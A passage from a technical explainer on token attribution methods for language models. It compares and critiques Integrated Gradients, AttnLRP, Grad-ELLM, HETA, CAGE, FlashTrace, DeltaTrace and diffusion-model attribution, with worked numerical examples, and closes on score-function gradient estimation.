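Two paths with the same start and end can also give different scores. In the example, suppose a rises from 0 to 1 while b stays at 0, and then b rises. The whole increase in f happens while a is rising, so a gets a score of 1 and b gets 0. If b rises first, b gets 1 and a gets 0. Both results satisfy completeness, so satisfying completeness doesn't guarantee that the scores are right. The straight line has the advantage of treating the two statements equally.

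Researchers have tried other paths because the straight line passes through points that aren't the embeddings of any token. Sequential Integrated Gradients, which Joseph Enguehard published in 2023, moves one word at a time from the baseline to its real embedding and keeps every other word at its own real embedding. This keeps each intermediate input close to the real sentence, but it requires a separate path for every word. In the example, it gives both statements a score of 0, because b = 1 throughout a's path and f never changes. It therefore measures what a word adds to all the others, and misses information that the prompt states twice.

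### When the scores do not add up

The proof of completeness requires a smooth function, but some language models are not smooth. In a mixture-of-experts model such as OLMoE, a component called the router picks the few sub-networks, or experts, that process each token. As the input moves along the path, the router can switch to other experts, which can make the output jump.

Suppose a function is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second. Its gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. Integrated Gradients therefore produces attributions that sum to 0, even though the function's value changes by 1. The residual stays at 100% of that change with any number of steps.

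Nguyen used 60 questions to test whether this happens in OLMoE-1B-7B. In one condition, the router chose experts separately at each point on the path. In the other, the software reused the experts chosen for the real input at every point, but the weights that combine their outputs could still change.

| Integration steps | Median residual, experts chosen afresh | Median residual, experts frozen |
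|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | not given |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Freezing the experts lowered the residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200 steps. The same code recovered the exact scores on a linear model, so a simple programming error is unlikely. In smaller trials on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral 8x7B, the residual was also large and erratic until the experts were frozen, and even then it did not fall to a clean minimum.

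This is good evidence that switching experts causes most of the problem. But freezing the choice of experts also changes the function. Near the baseline, the model now uses experts it would not normally use there, so the scores add up to the change in a modified model's output.

Nguyen also measured the residual in two versions of Steerling-8B, a base version with only general training and an instruct version trained further to follow instructions.

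| Steps | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 97% | 88% | 47% | 26% | 18% | – | – | – |
| Instruct version | 128% | 72% | 74% | 27% | 21% | 24% | 15% | 13% |

More steps generally help here. Nguyen's explanation is that a diffusion model makes its discrete choice, the order in which it fills in the masked positions, while generating the text. The attribution replays that order, so the order cannot change along the path. The comparison with OLMoE is weak evidence for this, because Steerling also differs from it in architecture, size and training data. He did not run the diffusion model until the residual settled either, so he compares only the shapes of the curves.

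The one-step column shows the results for gradient-times-input. Its residual is about 100% or more, so its scores give almost no information about the size of the total change. Even 2,048 steps, far more than most users have the compute to run, left 13% unexplained.

A large residual is a reason to distrust the sizes of the scores, but not enough to reject the token ranking they give. On OLMoE, the residual correlated only weakly (−0.26 and −0.22) with how far the ranking beat random rankings in tests that removed or restored tokens.

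### AttnLRP

Another way to deal with flat or misleading gradients is to change the backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output logit and divides it among the values that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the embeddings. If a unit computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4, the two inputs receive 6 and −2, which add up to 4. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends LRP to the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind almost all current language models.

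In practice, AttnLRP is gradient-times-input with altered derivatives. LXT's software guide, "How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?", lists three kinds of layer that need these changes.

At an activation function, the backward pass uses the output divided by the input in place of the derivative. Many models use the SiLU function, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 2, its output is 1.76 and its derivative is 1.09, so gradient-times-input gives 2.18, more than the output. The ratio is 0.88, and 2 × 0.88 gives the output, 1.76. At about x = −1.28, the derivative is 0, so gradient-times-input gives 0, although the output is −0.28. The ratio there is 0.22, and multiplying it by the input gives −0.28.

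In attention, the model multiplies value vectors, which carry information from each position, by attention weights, which determine how much of it to use. Gradient-times-input counts a product twice, because for a × b it assigns the full a × b to each factor. AttnLRP assigns half to each. Earlier versions of LRP for transformers treated the attention weights as constants and assigned the whole product to the values, which left out why the model attended to one word and not another.

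Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its own size. If the vector doubles, the output stays the same, so gradient-times-input across such a layer adds up to 0 whatever the output is. LRP treats the divisor as a constant, so the scores add up to the output again.

The scores still don't add up exactly to the logit. Arras and colleagues explain that constants in the network, called biases, absorb part of the logit, and that AttnLRP's rule for the softmax inside attention doesn't preserve the total.

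AttnLRP's scores also depend on how a network computes a function. For example, f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) expands to a + b − ab. At a = b = 1, Integrated Gradients gives each statement 0.5 whichever form the network computes. If the network computes the expanded form, AttnLRP's halving rule also gives each statement 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, in one pass. If it computes the original form, both brackets are 0, so nothing flows back through their product and each statement gets 0.

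The method's main attraction is that it needs little computation. *AttnLRP* reports that it takes about as much as a single backward pass, with no baseline or number of steps to choose. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers and report that it is more faithful than existing methods. Arras and colleagues also describe it as the best performer in that evaluation, but two of them, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, helped develop it.

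### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, stops the backward pass before it reaches the embeddings. At each selected layer, it takes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention block's output at the last position. It multiplies this gradient by each token's value vector and by a weight that measures how closely the token's key matches the last position's query. It then sets negative results to zero and sums the scores across layers.

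Huang and Chan compute the weight by rescaling attention's underlying match scores to run from 0 to 1. This spreads credit more widely than the model's own attention weights, which the softmax often concentrates on a few tokens. Because the rescaled scores are never negative, Grad-ELLM can't show that a word counted against the output. It also credits a late layer's value vector to the word at that position, although by then the vector contains information from earlier words.

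The Grad-ELLM paper compares its method with eight alternatives, including random scores, on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The five datasets cover sentiment, yes-or-no questions and open-ended writing. One of the two measures zeroes token embeddings at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be zeroed, and records how much the next-token probabilities change. The scores are adjusted so that every method removes the same number of tokens on average. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, 0.919 against 0.887 for the runner-up on one and 0.520 against 0.517 on the other. On the other measure, which keeps the high-scoring tokens instead, it was not the best on either model.

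The larger lead depends on one dataset. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, scores on that model ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4, while scores on the other four datasets were all below 0.82. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average is 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for raw attention weights. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for each model and dataset using the same measures they then reported, which favours their method.

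On the model with the smaller lead, none of the three older methods beat random scores, which averaged 0.499. Integrated Gradients had the same average, and the gradient norm and gradient-times-input averaged slightly less. On the other model, all three beat random scores comfortably.

Speed is Grad-ELLM's clearest advantage. The times below are seconds per film review.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
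|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| Value Zeroing, which blanks tokens one by one | 45.20 | 47.80 |

### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes. A zero gradient can hide a curve, and the second derivative can reveal it. Their score for token i is

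score = Mᵢ × (0.5 × Sᵢ + 0.5 × Iᵢ)

Mᵢ estimates how much information flows from the token to the predicted position through the attention layers. Sᵢ is the size of the second derivatives of the target's log-probability. The full matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, would be far too large to compute, so HETA estimates Sᵢ by multiplying the matrix by random vectors. Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the token. None of the three can be negative, so HETA, like Grad-ELLM, doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the target's probability.

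The curvature term misses second derivatives that involve two tokens, because the random vectors for a token are zero outside that token's embedding and HETA uses the result only at that same token. In the example with a and b, the only nonzero second derivative involves both, so Sᵢ is 0 for each statement. Iᵢ is also 0, because removing one statement changes nothing. HETA therefore gives both statements a score of 0, as the plain gradient does. An appendix to the paper defines Sᵢ differently, in a way that would include the interaction.

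HETA scored far higher than other methods on a test of long-range word associations with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. It scored 10.3 on a measure called Soft-NC, compared with 2.05 for the best alternative and 1.87 for Integrated Gradients. But Soft-NC is the unadjusted version of Huang and Chan's measure, and they found that methods score higher on it if they give high scores to many words.

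A second test used 2,000 passages, each joining an irrelevant story excerpt to a scientific passage that contained the answer to a question. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the words that supported the answer. The measure is the share of attribution on those words minus the share on the story, where all shares add up to 1. HETA's scores are never negative, so the result can't exceed 1. Pramanik and colleagues report 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, so either the definition or the numbers must be wrong.

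HETA's advantage is much smaller in a more conventional deletion test. It scored 0.60, compared with 0.52 for Integrated Gradients and 0.59 for a method called GiLOT, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04 between runs. HETA may well be better than Integrated Gradients, but its 0.01 lead over GiLOT is within the variation between runs. Any test that removes tokens also favors HETA, because Iᵢ already measures what happens when a token is removed.

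Pramanik and colleagues report that scoring 1,000 prompts on one A100 graphics card takes 455 seconds at 512 tokens per prompt and 1,230 seconds at 2,048 tokens. Approximating the second derivatives and splitting the longer prompts into overlapping windows cut the 2,048-token time to 580 seconds. Even the 455-second figure is hard to believe. Computing Iᵢ takes a forward pass for each token, so 1,000 prompts would need about 512,000 passes through GPT-J, or more than 1,100 per second. The timed version probably used a shortcut that the algorithm in the paper doesn't include.

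For most purposes, HETA's benefits do not yet justify its added complexity. Gradient-times-input is a reasonable first method to try, and Integrated Gradients or AttnLRP is a sensible second when the gradients may be saturated.

### What the common tools compute

Few people write this code themselves, and the tools differ in what they score. Huang and Chan used Inseq, a library for explaining generated text, to run the older methods in their comparison. According to Nguyen, Inseq and Captum typically explain the log-probability of one next token, and both can assign attribution scores to the generated prefix as well as the prompt. Captum can also score a whole response.

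Sequence Salience, a visual tool for debugging prompts, computes attribution scores with respect to a part of the response that the user selects. It offers two scoring methods, the gradient norm and gradient-times-input, and can combine token scores into scores for words, sentences or paragraphs.

If a tool scores both the prompt and the generated prefix, users can drop the prefix's scores to get scores for the prompt alone. With gradient-times-input, this gives the same result as holding the prefix fixed, because both use the gradient at the real input. The results differ with Integrated Gradients, because the tool moves the prefix from the baseline to its real embeddings along with the prompt, which changes the prompt's gradients at every step before the last.

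## Tracing influence through text the model has already written

Suppose a prompt reads "Anna was born in the city that hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics. Which sea is closest to her birthplace?" and the model answers "She was born in Barcelona, so the closest sea is the Mediterranean." When the model predicts "Mediterranean", the word "Barcelona" is already part of its input, and the prediction may depend on it far more than on "1992" or "Olympics". Those words still influenced the answer, because without them the model would probably not have written "Barcelona".

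The direct influence of "1992" on "Mediterranean" is its effect when the words already written are held fixed. Its indirect influence is its effect through the choice of "Barcelona", and its total influence combines the two. Teacher forcing leaves out the indirect influence because it feeds "Barcelona" to the model as a fixed embedding, so no derivative connects that embedding to the prompt words that led the model to choose it. The gradient still includes the prompt's effect through the hidden states at that position, but it doesn't account for the fact that a different prompt might have put a different word there.

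Summing direct attributions over the whole response recovers some of the missing influence, because the sum includes the log-probability of "Barcelona". The sum misses nothing that made the entire response likely, but it is a poor way to explain why the model answered "Mediterranean", because it counts every output token equally. A prompt word that only led to an aside can get as much credit as one that determined the city.

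### Credit for the model's own words

If an attribution method scores the generated prefix as well as the prompt, the prefix often gets a large share of the attribution. In Nguyen's question-answering experiments, the prefix received 29% of the total absolute attribution on average, even though the answers were short. The question received 25%, the system prompt (the standing instructions before the question) 10%, and the template tokens the other 36%.

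Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such scores as if they explained the prompt's role. In his example, a model's summary contains a fact that isn't in the source document. Most of the attribution for the invented word goes to the summary's preceding words, and little goes to the document. These scores only show which tokens helped to predict the next one, and in fluent text the preceding words almost always do. The document's low score therefore doesn't show that it had nothing to do with the error.

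To find what in the document favoured the invented word, Nguyen recommends holding fixed the summary written so far (the prefix) and scoring only the document. In his experiments, this changed the ranking of the prompt tokens as well as their totals. The new ranking correlated at 0.63 with the old one, and the two shared only 56% of their top five tokens. The choice of whether to hold the prefix fixed also affects the remedy, because high scores for the prefix suggest a change to decoding, while high scores for a passage suggest a problem with the document.

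With the prefix held fixed, the gradient still measures only direct influence. If an invented word in a summary follows from a mistake two sentences earlier, the passage that led to the mistake may get a low score.

The problem gets worse when a model reasons at length before answering. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, gave Qwen3 8B questions that required several facts scattered through a long text, then applied AttnLRP to the final answer. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. When they ranked the prompt tokens alone, the proportion of needed tokens in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10% with extended reasoning, so dropping the model's own tokens from the plot doesn't solve the problem.

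### From direct to total influence

One way to recover the prompt's indirect influence is to pass credit backwards through the response until it reaches the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) does this with CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which works with any attribution method that can explain one output token at a time.

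1. For each generated token, score every earlier token in the prompt and the response. Put the scores in a table with one row per generated token.
2. Replace negative scores with 0.
3. Divide each row by its sum, so that its entries add up to 1.
4. Add a row of zeros for each prompt token, because the model didn't generate the prompt. The result is a square matrix A, in which the entry in row i and column j is the share of token i's credit that goes directly to token j.
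5. Compute the total influence, Y = A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.
6. Add up the rows of Y for the output tokens of interest, and read off the prompt columns.

Step 5 works because A(I − A)⁻¹ equals A + A² + A³ + …. The matrix A holds the direct influence, A² the influence through one intermediate token, A³ the influence through two, and so on. Tokens depend only on earlier tokens, so every chain ends and the later terms are zero. Walker and Ewetz also give a formula for a single row, but as written it stops after one intermediate token, so the matrix form is safer to implement.

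Take a prompt of two tokens, p₁ and p₂, and a response of two tokens, g₁ and g₂. After step 3, the rows for the generated tokens are:

| | p₁ | p₂ | g₁ | g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| g₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

The direct score of p₂ for g₂ is twice that of p₁. But 0.7 of g₂'s credit goes to g₁, and most of g₁'s credit goes to p₁.

| | Direct | Through g₁ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
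| p₁ | 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.73 |
| p₂ | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.27 |

The ranking reverses. The two totals add up to 1 for a response of any length, because each generated token passes on all its credit.

CAGE is best suited to explaining part of a response. If g₁ and g₂ are both in the output being explained, step 6 gives p₁ a total of 0.9 + 0.73 = 1.63. This counts p₁'s influence on g₁ twice, once because g₁ is part of that output and once because g₂ depends on g₁.

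### How much CAGE improves the scores

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen 3 (4B and 8B), mostly scoring sentences instead of tokens. They used three datasets to compare it with adding up the direct scores. In Facts, the model is given nine Wikipedia claims and has to return three of them. Math has arithmetic word problems padded with the words "Unrelated sentence.", and MoreHopQA has questions that require several steps of reasoning about a passage.

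The largest gains are in a measure called attribution coverage, which they computed only on Math. It is the proportion of the real problem sentences whose share of the attribution is between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE raised coverage by 40% on average and by 134% at most, and it improved 17 of 20 combinations of model and base method. The average gain varies enormously between base methods:

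| Base method | Average gain in coverage across the four models |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4% |
| Attention weights times Integrated Gradients | 7% |
| Context length probing, which blanks sentences and measures the change in the whole next-token distribution | 15% |
| ReAGent, which replaces text with another model's suggestions | 84% |
| Perturbation, which blanks sentences and measures the drop in log-probability | 90% |

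Most of the headline figure therefore comes from methods that don't use gradients. Coverage is also a weak measure. Suppose a problem has three real sentences and two distractors, and a method gives all five the same score. Each real sentence gets 20% of the attribution, which is within the accepted range of 16.7% to 50%, so the method has perfect coverage even though it doesn't distinguish real sentences from distractors.

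Deletion tests are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz blanked the prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, across three datasets, four models, five base methods and two ways of summarising the fall. The average improvement was 11% to 16%, depending on the set of experiments, and the largest was 37%. The benefit for gradient methods is consistent but usually modest. With Integrated Gradients, the improvement ranged from 1% to 18% on RISE, the simpler of the two summaries.

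### Proportional splits and missing negatives

CAGE divides g₁'s credit between p₁ and p₂ in the same proportions, regardless of which property of g₁ affected g₂. Suppose g₁ is the number "12", p₁ determined the amount, and p₂ caused it to be written in digits instead of words. If g₂ depends only on the amount, p₂ should get no credit through g₁, but CAGE still gives it 0.07.

Walker and Ewetz defend this linear flow of influence as an abstraction that doesn't try to reproduce the model's computation, and they point out that Integrated Gradients and other established methods also simplify. The comparison favors CAGE too much, because a large residual in Integrated Gradients indicates a bad approximation, while CAGE's scores add up to 1 by construction and provide no such check. Measuring the indirect influence itself would require generating g₁ again without p₁, which introduces sampling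 randomness.

Removing negative scores hides opposing influence. If the raw scores for g₁ were +9 for p₁ and −4 for p₂, step 2 would give p₁ all the credit, as if p₂ had no effect on g₁. Walker and Ewetz defend the removal on the grounds that negative numbers make the calculation unstable. Dividing the raw scores by their sum gives shares of 1.8 and −0.8, and multiplying many such numbers along a chain produces huge values whose signs keep flipping. They add that layer-wise relevance propagation and other methods have also suppressed negative signals.

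They tested both choices on 100 MoreHopQA questions by leaving out steps of the procedure. The table gives the RISE deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Base method and model | Direct scores, no negatives | Full CAGE | Rows not normalised | Rows not normalised, negatives kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, Qwen 3 8B | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Perturbation, Qwen 3 14B | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |
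| Attention times Integrated Gradients, Qwen 3 8B | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |

Walker and Ewetz conclude that normalising the rows and discarding negative values are both essential. Their results support normalising the rows of perturbation scores, which accounts for much or all of CAGE's advantage there. With gradient-based scores, the result was very slightly better without normalisation. Keeping the negative values changed the scores in the table by at most 0.008, and did not always make them worse.

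The experiment also omits the most interesting variant, which keeps negative values and normalises the rows. Dividing each row by the sum of its absolute values would turn +9 and −4 into 0.69 and −0.31. Influence traced through a chain of these values couldn't grow without limit, because each row's absolute values would add up to at most 1. Positive and negative influences could still cancel, but a prompt word that pushed against the answer would be visible.

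### Long reasoning

CAGE requires a row of scores for every generated token. A 5,000-token response therefore needs 5,000 backward passes with gradient-times-input, or 100,000 with 20-step Integrated Gradients. Pan and colleagues estimate that Integrated Gradients can take over 10 hours at this length. Their alternative, FlashTrace, reduces the work by explaining many tokens at once.

FlashTrace doesn't use gradients. It splits each layer's output vector y into the contributions that add up to it, and scores a contribution z by how much y would shrink without it:

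importance of z = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

Here ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. If y = (3, 1) and z = (2, 0), removing z reduces ‖y‖₁ from 4 to 2, so z scores 2. A contribution that makes y smaller scores 0, so FlashTrace gives no negative scores either.

FlashTrace saves computation because token j's contribution to position i is an attention weight αᵢⱼ times a vector vⱼ that doesn't depend on i. Its contribution to a whole span of positions is therefore vⱼ times the sum of the attention weights, so vⱼ has to be computed only once. For M target tokens in a context of N tokens, this cuts the number of compute-intensive vector calculations from about M × N to N. However, contributions to different target positions can cancel before FlashTrace scores them.

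To trace influence through the reasoning, FlashTrace first explains the final answer by scoring the prompt and reasoning tokens. It then explains all the reasoning tokens together, weighting each by its first-round score. A prompt token's final score is its first-round score plus ρ times its second-round score, where ρ is the share of first-round credit that went to the reasoning. With the numbers from the CAGE example, p₁ gets 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73, the same as before. The two methods differ on longer chains. FlashTrace can repeat the second step, but Pan and colleagues ran it only once in their main experiments, so any credit that landed on reasoning tokens in the second round was not traced further.

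For a 5,000-token target, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative, Information Flow Routes (IFR), took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with an exhaustive version that traces every reasoning token separately. On MoreHopQA, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and the exhaustive version took 11.2. FlashTrace's RISE score was 0.128, compared with 0.116 for the exhaustive version (lower is better). The researchers describe FlashTrace as matching the exhaustive version, though its score is about 10% worse.

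One repetition may miss influence that is spread over many weak paths. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images, and added up all the paths with essentially the same matrix formula as CAGE. In one example, the key image patch, showing an officer's cap, ranked 164th of 176 by direct influence, 51st by the strongest path alone, and 2nd by the sum of all paths. This is only one example, and FlashTrace does not work by following the strongest path. On the MMStar benchmark, the paper's method had a deletion score of 0.180 against FlashTrace's 0.204, but the method also rescales image scores relative to text scores, which may account for some of the difference.

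The same idea applies to conversations in which a model's earlier turns feed into later ones. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each turn back through the turns before it. It reports that this raised the proportion of true source turns found by attention-based scores from 18% to 87% on TauBench, a set of conversations with AI agents. A scorer that compared only the meaning of the texts, with no access to the model's internals, also improved, from 40% to 77%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from following the structure of the conversation, which isn't evidence about what the model computed.

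### Explaining the reasoning and the answer together

Another option is to explain the reasoning and the answer together as one response, which makes tracing unnecessary. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this while keeping negative scores. It runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the real prompt and once with the prompt tokens of interest replaced by end-of-text tokens. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the replaced prompt tokens.

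The method works backwards through the network like backpropagation, but it replaces each derivative with a secant slope, which is the change in a unit's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. If the input rises from 0 to 4 and the output from 0 to 1, the secant slope is 0.25, even if the function has flattened out by 4 and its derivative there is 0. Apart from rounding, the resulting scores add up to the difference in log-probability. Tokens with positive scores supported the response, and tokens with negative scores opposed it.

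On Qwen3 8B, DeltaTrace had the best RISE score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On MoreHopQA it scored 0.070 (lower is better), well below FlashTrace's 0.128 and the 0.116 that Pan and colleagues reported for exhaustive tracing. However, the test measures the probability of the full response, including the reasoning, which is the quantity DeltaTrace divides up. FlashTrace starts from the final answer, so the result doesn't show which method better explains an answer alone.

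Another of their tests does concern the answer alone, and it casts doubt on how much tracing helps. The task is to follow a chain of variable assignments through a long passage, and the measure is the proportion of the relevant tokens among the top-scoring 10%. These are the results for chains of two steps:

| Method | Pan and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | 14% | 81% |
| AttnLRP | 21% | 83% |
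| FlashTrace | 70% | 72% |
| DeltaTrace | – | 94% |

Liang and colleagues counted only tokens in the body of the passage, which probably explains much of the change. Under their rules, two methods that don't trace through the reasoning found more of the evidence than FlashTrace did. FlashTrace's large lead in the first column may therefore depend on which output the experimenters chose to explain and which tokens they chose to rank.

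### Text filled in over several rounds

A masked diffusion model fills in words over several rounds, not necessarily from left to right, so a word filled in during an early round can influence later ones on either side of it. If the prompt is "The capital of France is", we can ask which prompt words explain "Paris". Nguyen suggests also asking in which round the model settled on "Paris" rather than another capital.

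In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) compute separate attributions for each round and layer using their method, Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG).

1. Take the partly finished response at round t. The target score F is the summed log-probability of the tokens filled in so far, or a length-normalised version if their number grows between rounds.
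2. Run the model with the real prompt and record the hidden states a at the chosen layer.
3. Mask the prompt, leave the partly finished response unchanged, and record the hidden states a′ at the same layer.
4. Apply Integrated Gradients to F, with a′ as the baseline and a as the real input, so that hidden states take the place of embeddings.
5. Add up the entries at each position to get one score per token.

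The scores add up to the change in F from adding the prompt, up to numerical error, but only if the sum includes the response positions. Masking the prompt also changes the hidden states at those positions, so some of the prompt's effect appears in their scores and not in the scores at the prompt positions.

DLIG holds the partly finished response fixed, so each round's scores measure only direct influence. If a prompt word led the model to write a word in round 3, and that new word then determined another in round 10, the round-10 scores don't include the prompt word's indirect influence. Tracing it with a CAGE-style calculation would require a table ordered by round instead of by position.

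Aswal and Hudelot tested DLIG on DiffuGPT-M, a small model with 355 million parameters, using 64 rounds. In one experiment, the model filled in the third sentence of 1,000 five-sentence stories. It drew on the text both before and after the gap, but more on the text before. The model's sentences tended to be better when it relied more on the context, but this relationship appeared only in the later rounds. The sentences were poor overall, with a word-overlap score of about 12 out of 100 against the originals.

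A second experiment used logic puzzles made of invented facts, such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus", with two possible answers. The target was a contrastive score with the wrong answer as the foil. Support for the right answer was concentrated on the facts that lead to it, especially in the early rounds and the upper layers. It was nearly as concentrated in the 69 puzzles the model got wrong as in the 286 it got right. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the errors come from how the model uses the facts, not from attention to irrelevant ones. They excluded another 145 responses, which named the wrong subject or an answer that wasn't one of the two options, so the conclusion covers fewer than a third of the model's failures.

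## Why a gradient for one response may not predict the next

A gradient computed with teacher forcing explains a response that the model has already written. If someone changes the prompt and runs the model again, the new response may not contain the tokens whose log-probabilities went into the gradient.

Suppose a prompt asks a yes-or-no question and the model replies with a single token, "Yes", "Yeah" or "No". Let t be the size of a change to the prompt's embeddings in a fixed direction, with t = 0 at the real prompt.

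| Response | Probability at t = 0 | Rate of change with t | Gradient of the log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.25 |
| Yeah | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.667 |
| No | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.333 |

The rates add up to 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1. Each number in the last column is the rate divided by the probability.

In this example, the model answers "Yes" with probability 0.4 and "Yeah" with probability 0.3, and a change to the input alters these probabilities at rates of +0.1 and −0.2. The two words mean the same thing, and their combined probability of 0.7 changes at a rate of −0.1, so the change makes an affirmative answer less likely. If the model happens to answer "Yes", however, the log-probability gradient is 0.1/0.4 = +0.25, and the change seems to favour agreement. If it happens to answer "Yeah", the gradient is −0.2/0.3 ≈ −0.667. Two runs with the same prompt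 and the same meaning can therefore give attribution scores with opposite signs.

### Flat stretches and jumps

Differentiating the generated text itself doesn't solve the problem. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, an operation called argmax, and the derivative of argmax is zero almost everywhere (*Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing*, 2026). In the example, greedy decoding gives "Yes" at t = 0. If the rates stay constant, "Yes" and "Yeah" tie at t = −1/3, each with probability 0.367, and at lower values of t the output is "Yeah". The derivative is 0 on both sides of the tie and doesn't exist at the tie. Beam search, which keeps several candidate responses at once, is also discontinuous because it selects the highest-scoring candidates (*A Continuous Relaxation of Beam Search for End-to-end Training*, 2017).

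In a longer response, a jump affects everything after it. The next step receives the embedding of the chosen token, so changing the token makes that input jump from one embedding to another. In *Autoregressive Differentiable Method for Integer Programming*, El Harzli and Cao (2026) describe this effect in a transformer that writes solutions to optimisation problems one bit at a time, where switching an early bit changes the prefix for all the later ones. If "Yeah" replaces "Yes", the model predicts the second token from different text, and it may predict the third from text that differs in two places.

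Random sampling has the same jumps. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (Kim, Doucet and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard way to sample, the Gumbel-max trick. It adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and takes the token with the largest sum, which selects each token with exactly the model's probability. Once the random numbers are fixed, the response is a deterministic function of the logits, and it stays the same as the logits change until another token's sum ties with the largest.

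However, the average over many draws of the random numbers changes smoothly. In the example, a change of t = 0.01 switches the token in about 2 of every 1,000 draws, and about one of those two switches turns an affirmative answer into "No". The probability of an affirmative answer therefore falls by about 0.001, which matches the rate of −0.1 multiplied by 0.01. The other 998 draws don't change, so the whole effect comes from the few that switch.

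### The gradient of an expected outcome

Let the outcome f(y) be a number that depends on the response y. In the example, f is 1 for "Yes" and "Yeah" and 0 for "No". The expected outcome is the average of f over the responses the model might give, here 0.7. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys the general problem, found in both statistics and machine learning, of differentiating such an average with respect to the quantities that determine the response probabilities. Those quantities are a model's weights in most of the applications below and the prompt embeddings x in attribution, but the algebra is the same.

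The expected outcome is the sum of p(y | x) f(y) over all possible responses, so

∇E[f(y)] = Σ f(y) ∇p(y | x)

Because ∇log p = ∇p / p, we can replace ∇p with p ∇log p:

∇E[f(y)] = Σ p(y | x) f(y) ∇log p(y | x) = E[f(y) ∇log p(y | x)]

This is the score-function identity, also known as REINFORCE. It says that the gradient of the expected outcome is the average, over sampled responses, of the outcome times the log-probability gradient. In the example, it gives

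0.4 × 1 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1 × 0.667 + 0.3 × 0 × 0.333 = −0.1

which matches the rate found by adding the probabilities.

To use the identity, we sample several responses to the real prompt and compute the outcome of each. We then score each response by teacher forcing, backpropagate its log-probability to the prompt, multiply the gradient by the outcome, and average these products over the responses. The log-probabilities must come from the distribution that produced the samples, so if the software divides the logits by a temperature of 0.6 before sampling, the scoring step must do the same.

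*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) points out that the method doesn't require backpropagation through f or the sampled tokens. The outcome can therefore be a text-similarity score, a classifier's output or a person's rating.

When only a few short responses matter, such as "Yes" and "Yeah", one can add their probabilities and differentiate the sum instead of sampling. For a 50-token response, there are far too many affirmative wordings to list.

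### Noise, baselines and the number of samples

The identity is exact for the average over all possible responses, but the estimate from a single response is noisy. In the example, a single response gives an estimate of 0.25, −0.667 or 0. These estimates have a standard deviation of 0.39 around the true gradient of −0.1. Averaging over N responses gives a standard error of 0.39/√N, so it takes about 60 responses to reduce the error to 0.05, half the size of the gradient, and about 1,500 to reduce it to 0.01.

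The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline outcome b from f before multiplying. (This is unrelated to the baseline input in Integrated Gradients.) Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the formula in *GRACE*, which uses the identity to train language models:

∇E[f(y)] = E[(f(y) − b) ∇log p(y | x)]

The baseline doesn't change the average, because the log-probability gradients themselves average to 0. In the example, 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.667 + 0.3 × 0.333 = 0. But a good baseline reduces the noise considerably:

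| | No baseline | Baseline of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from "Yes" | 0.25 | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 |
| Estimate from "Yeah" | −0.667 | 0.3 × −0.667 = −0.2 |
| Estimate from "No" | 0 | −0.7 × 0.333 = −0.233 |
| Average | −0.1 | −0.1 |
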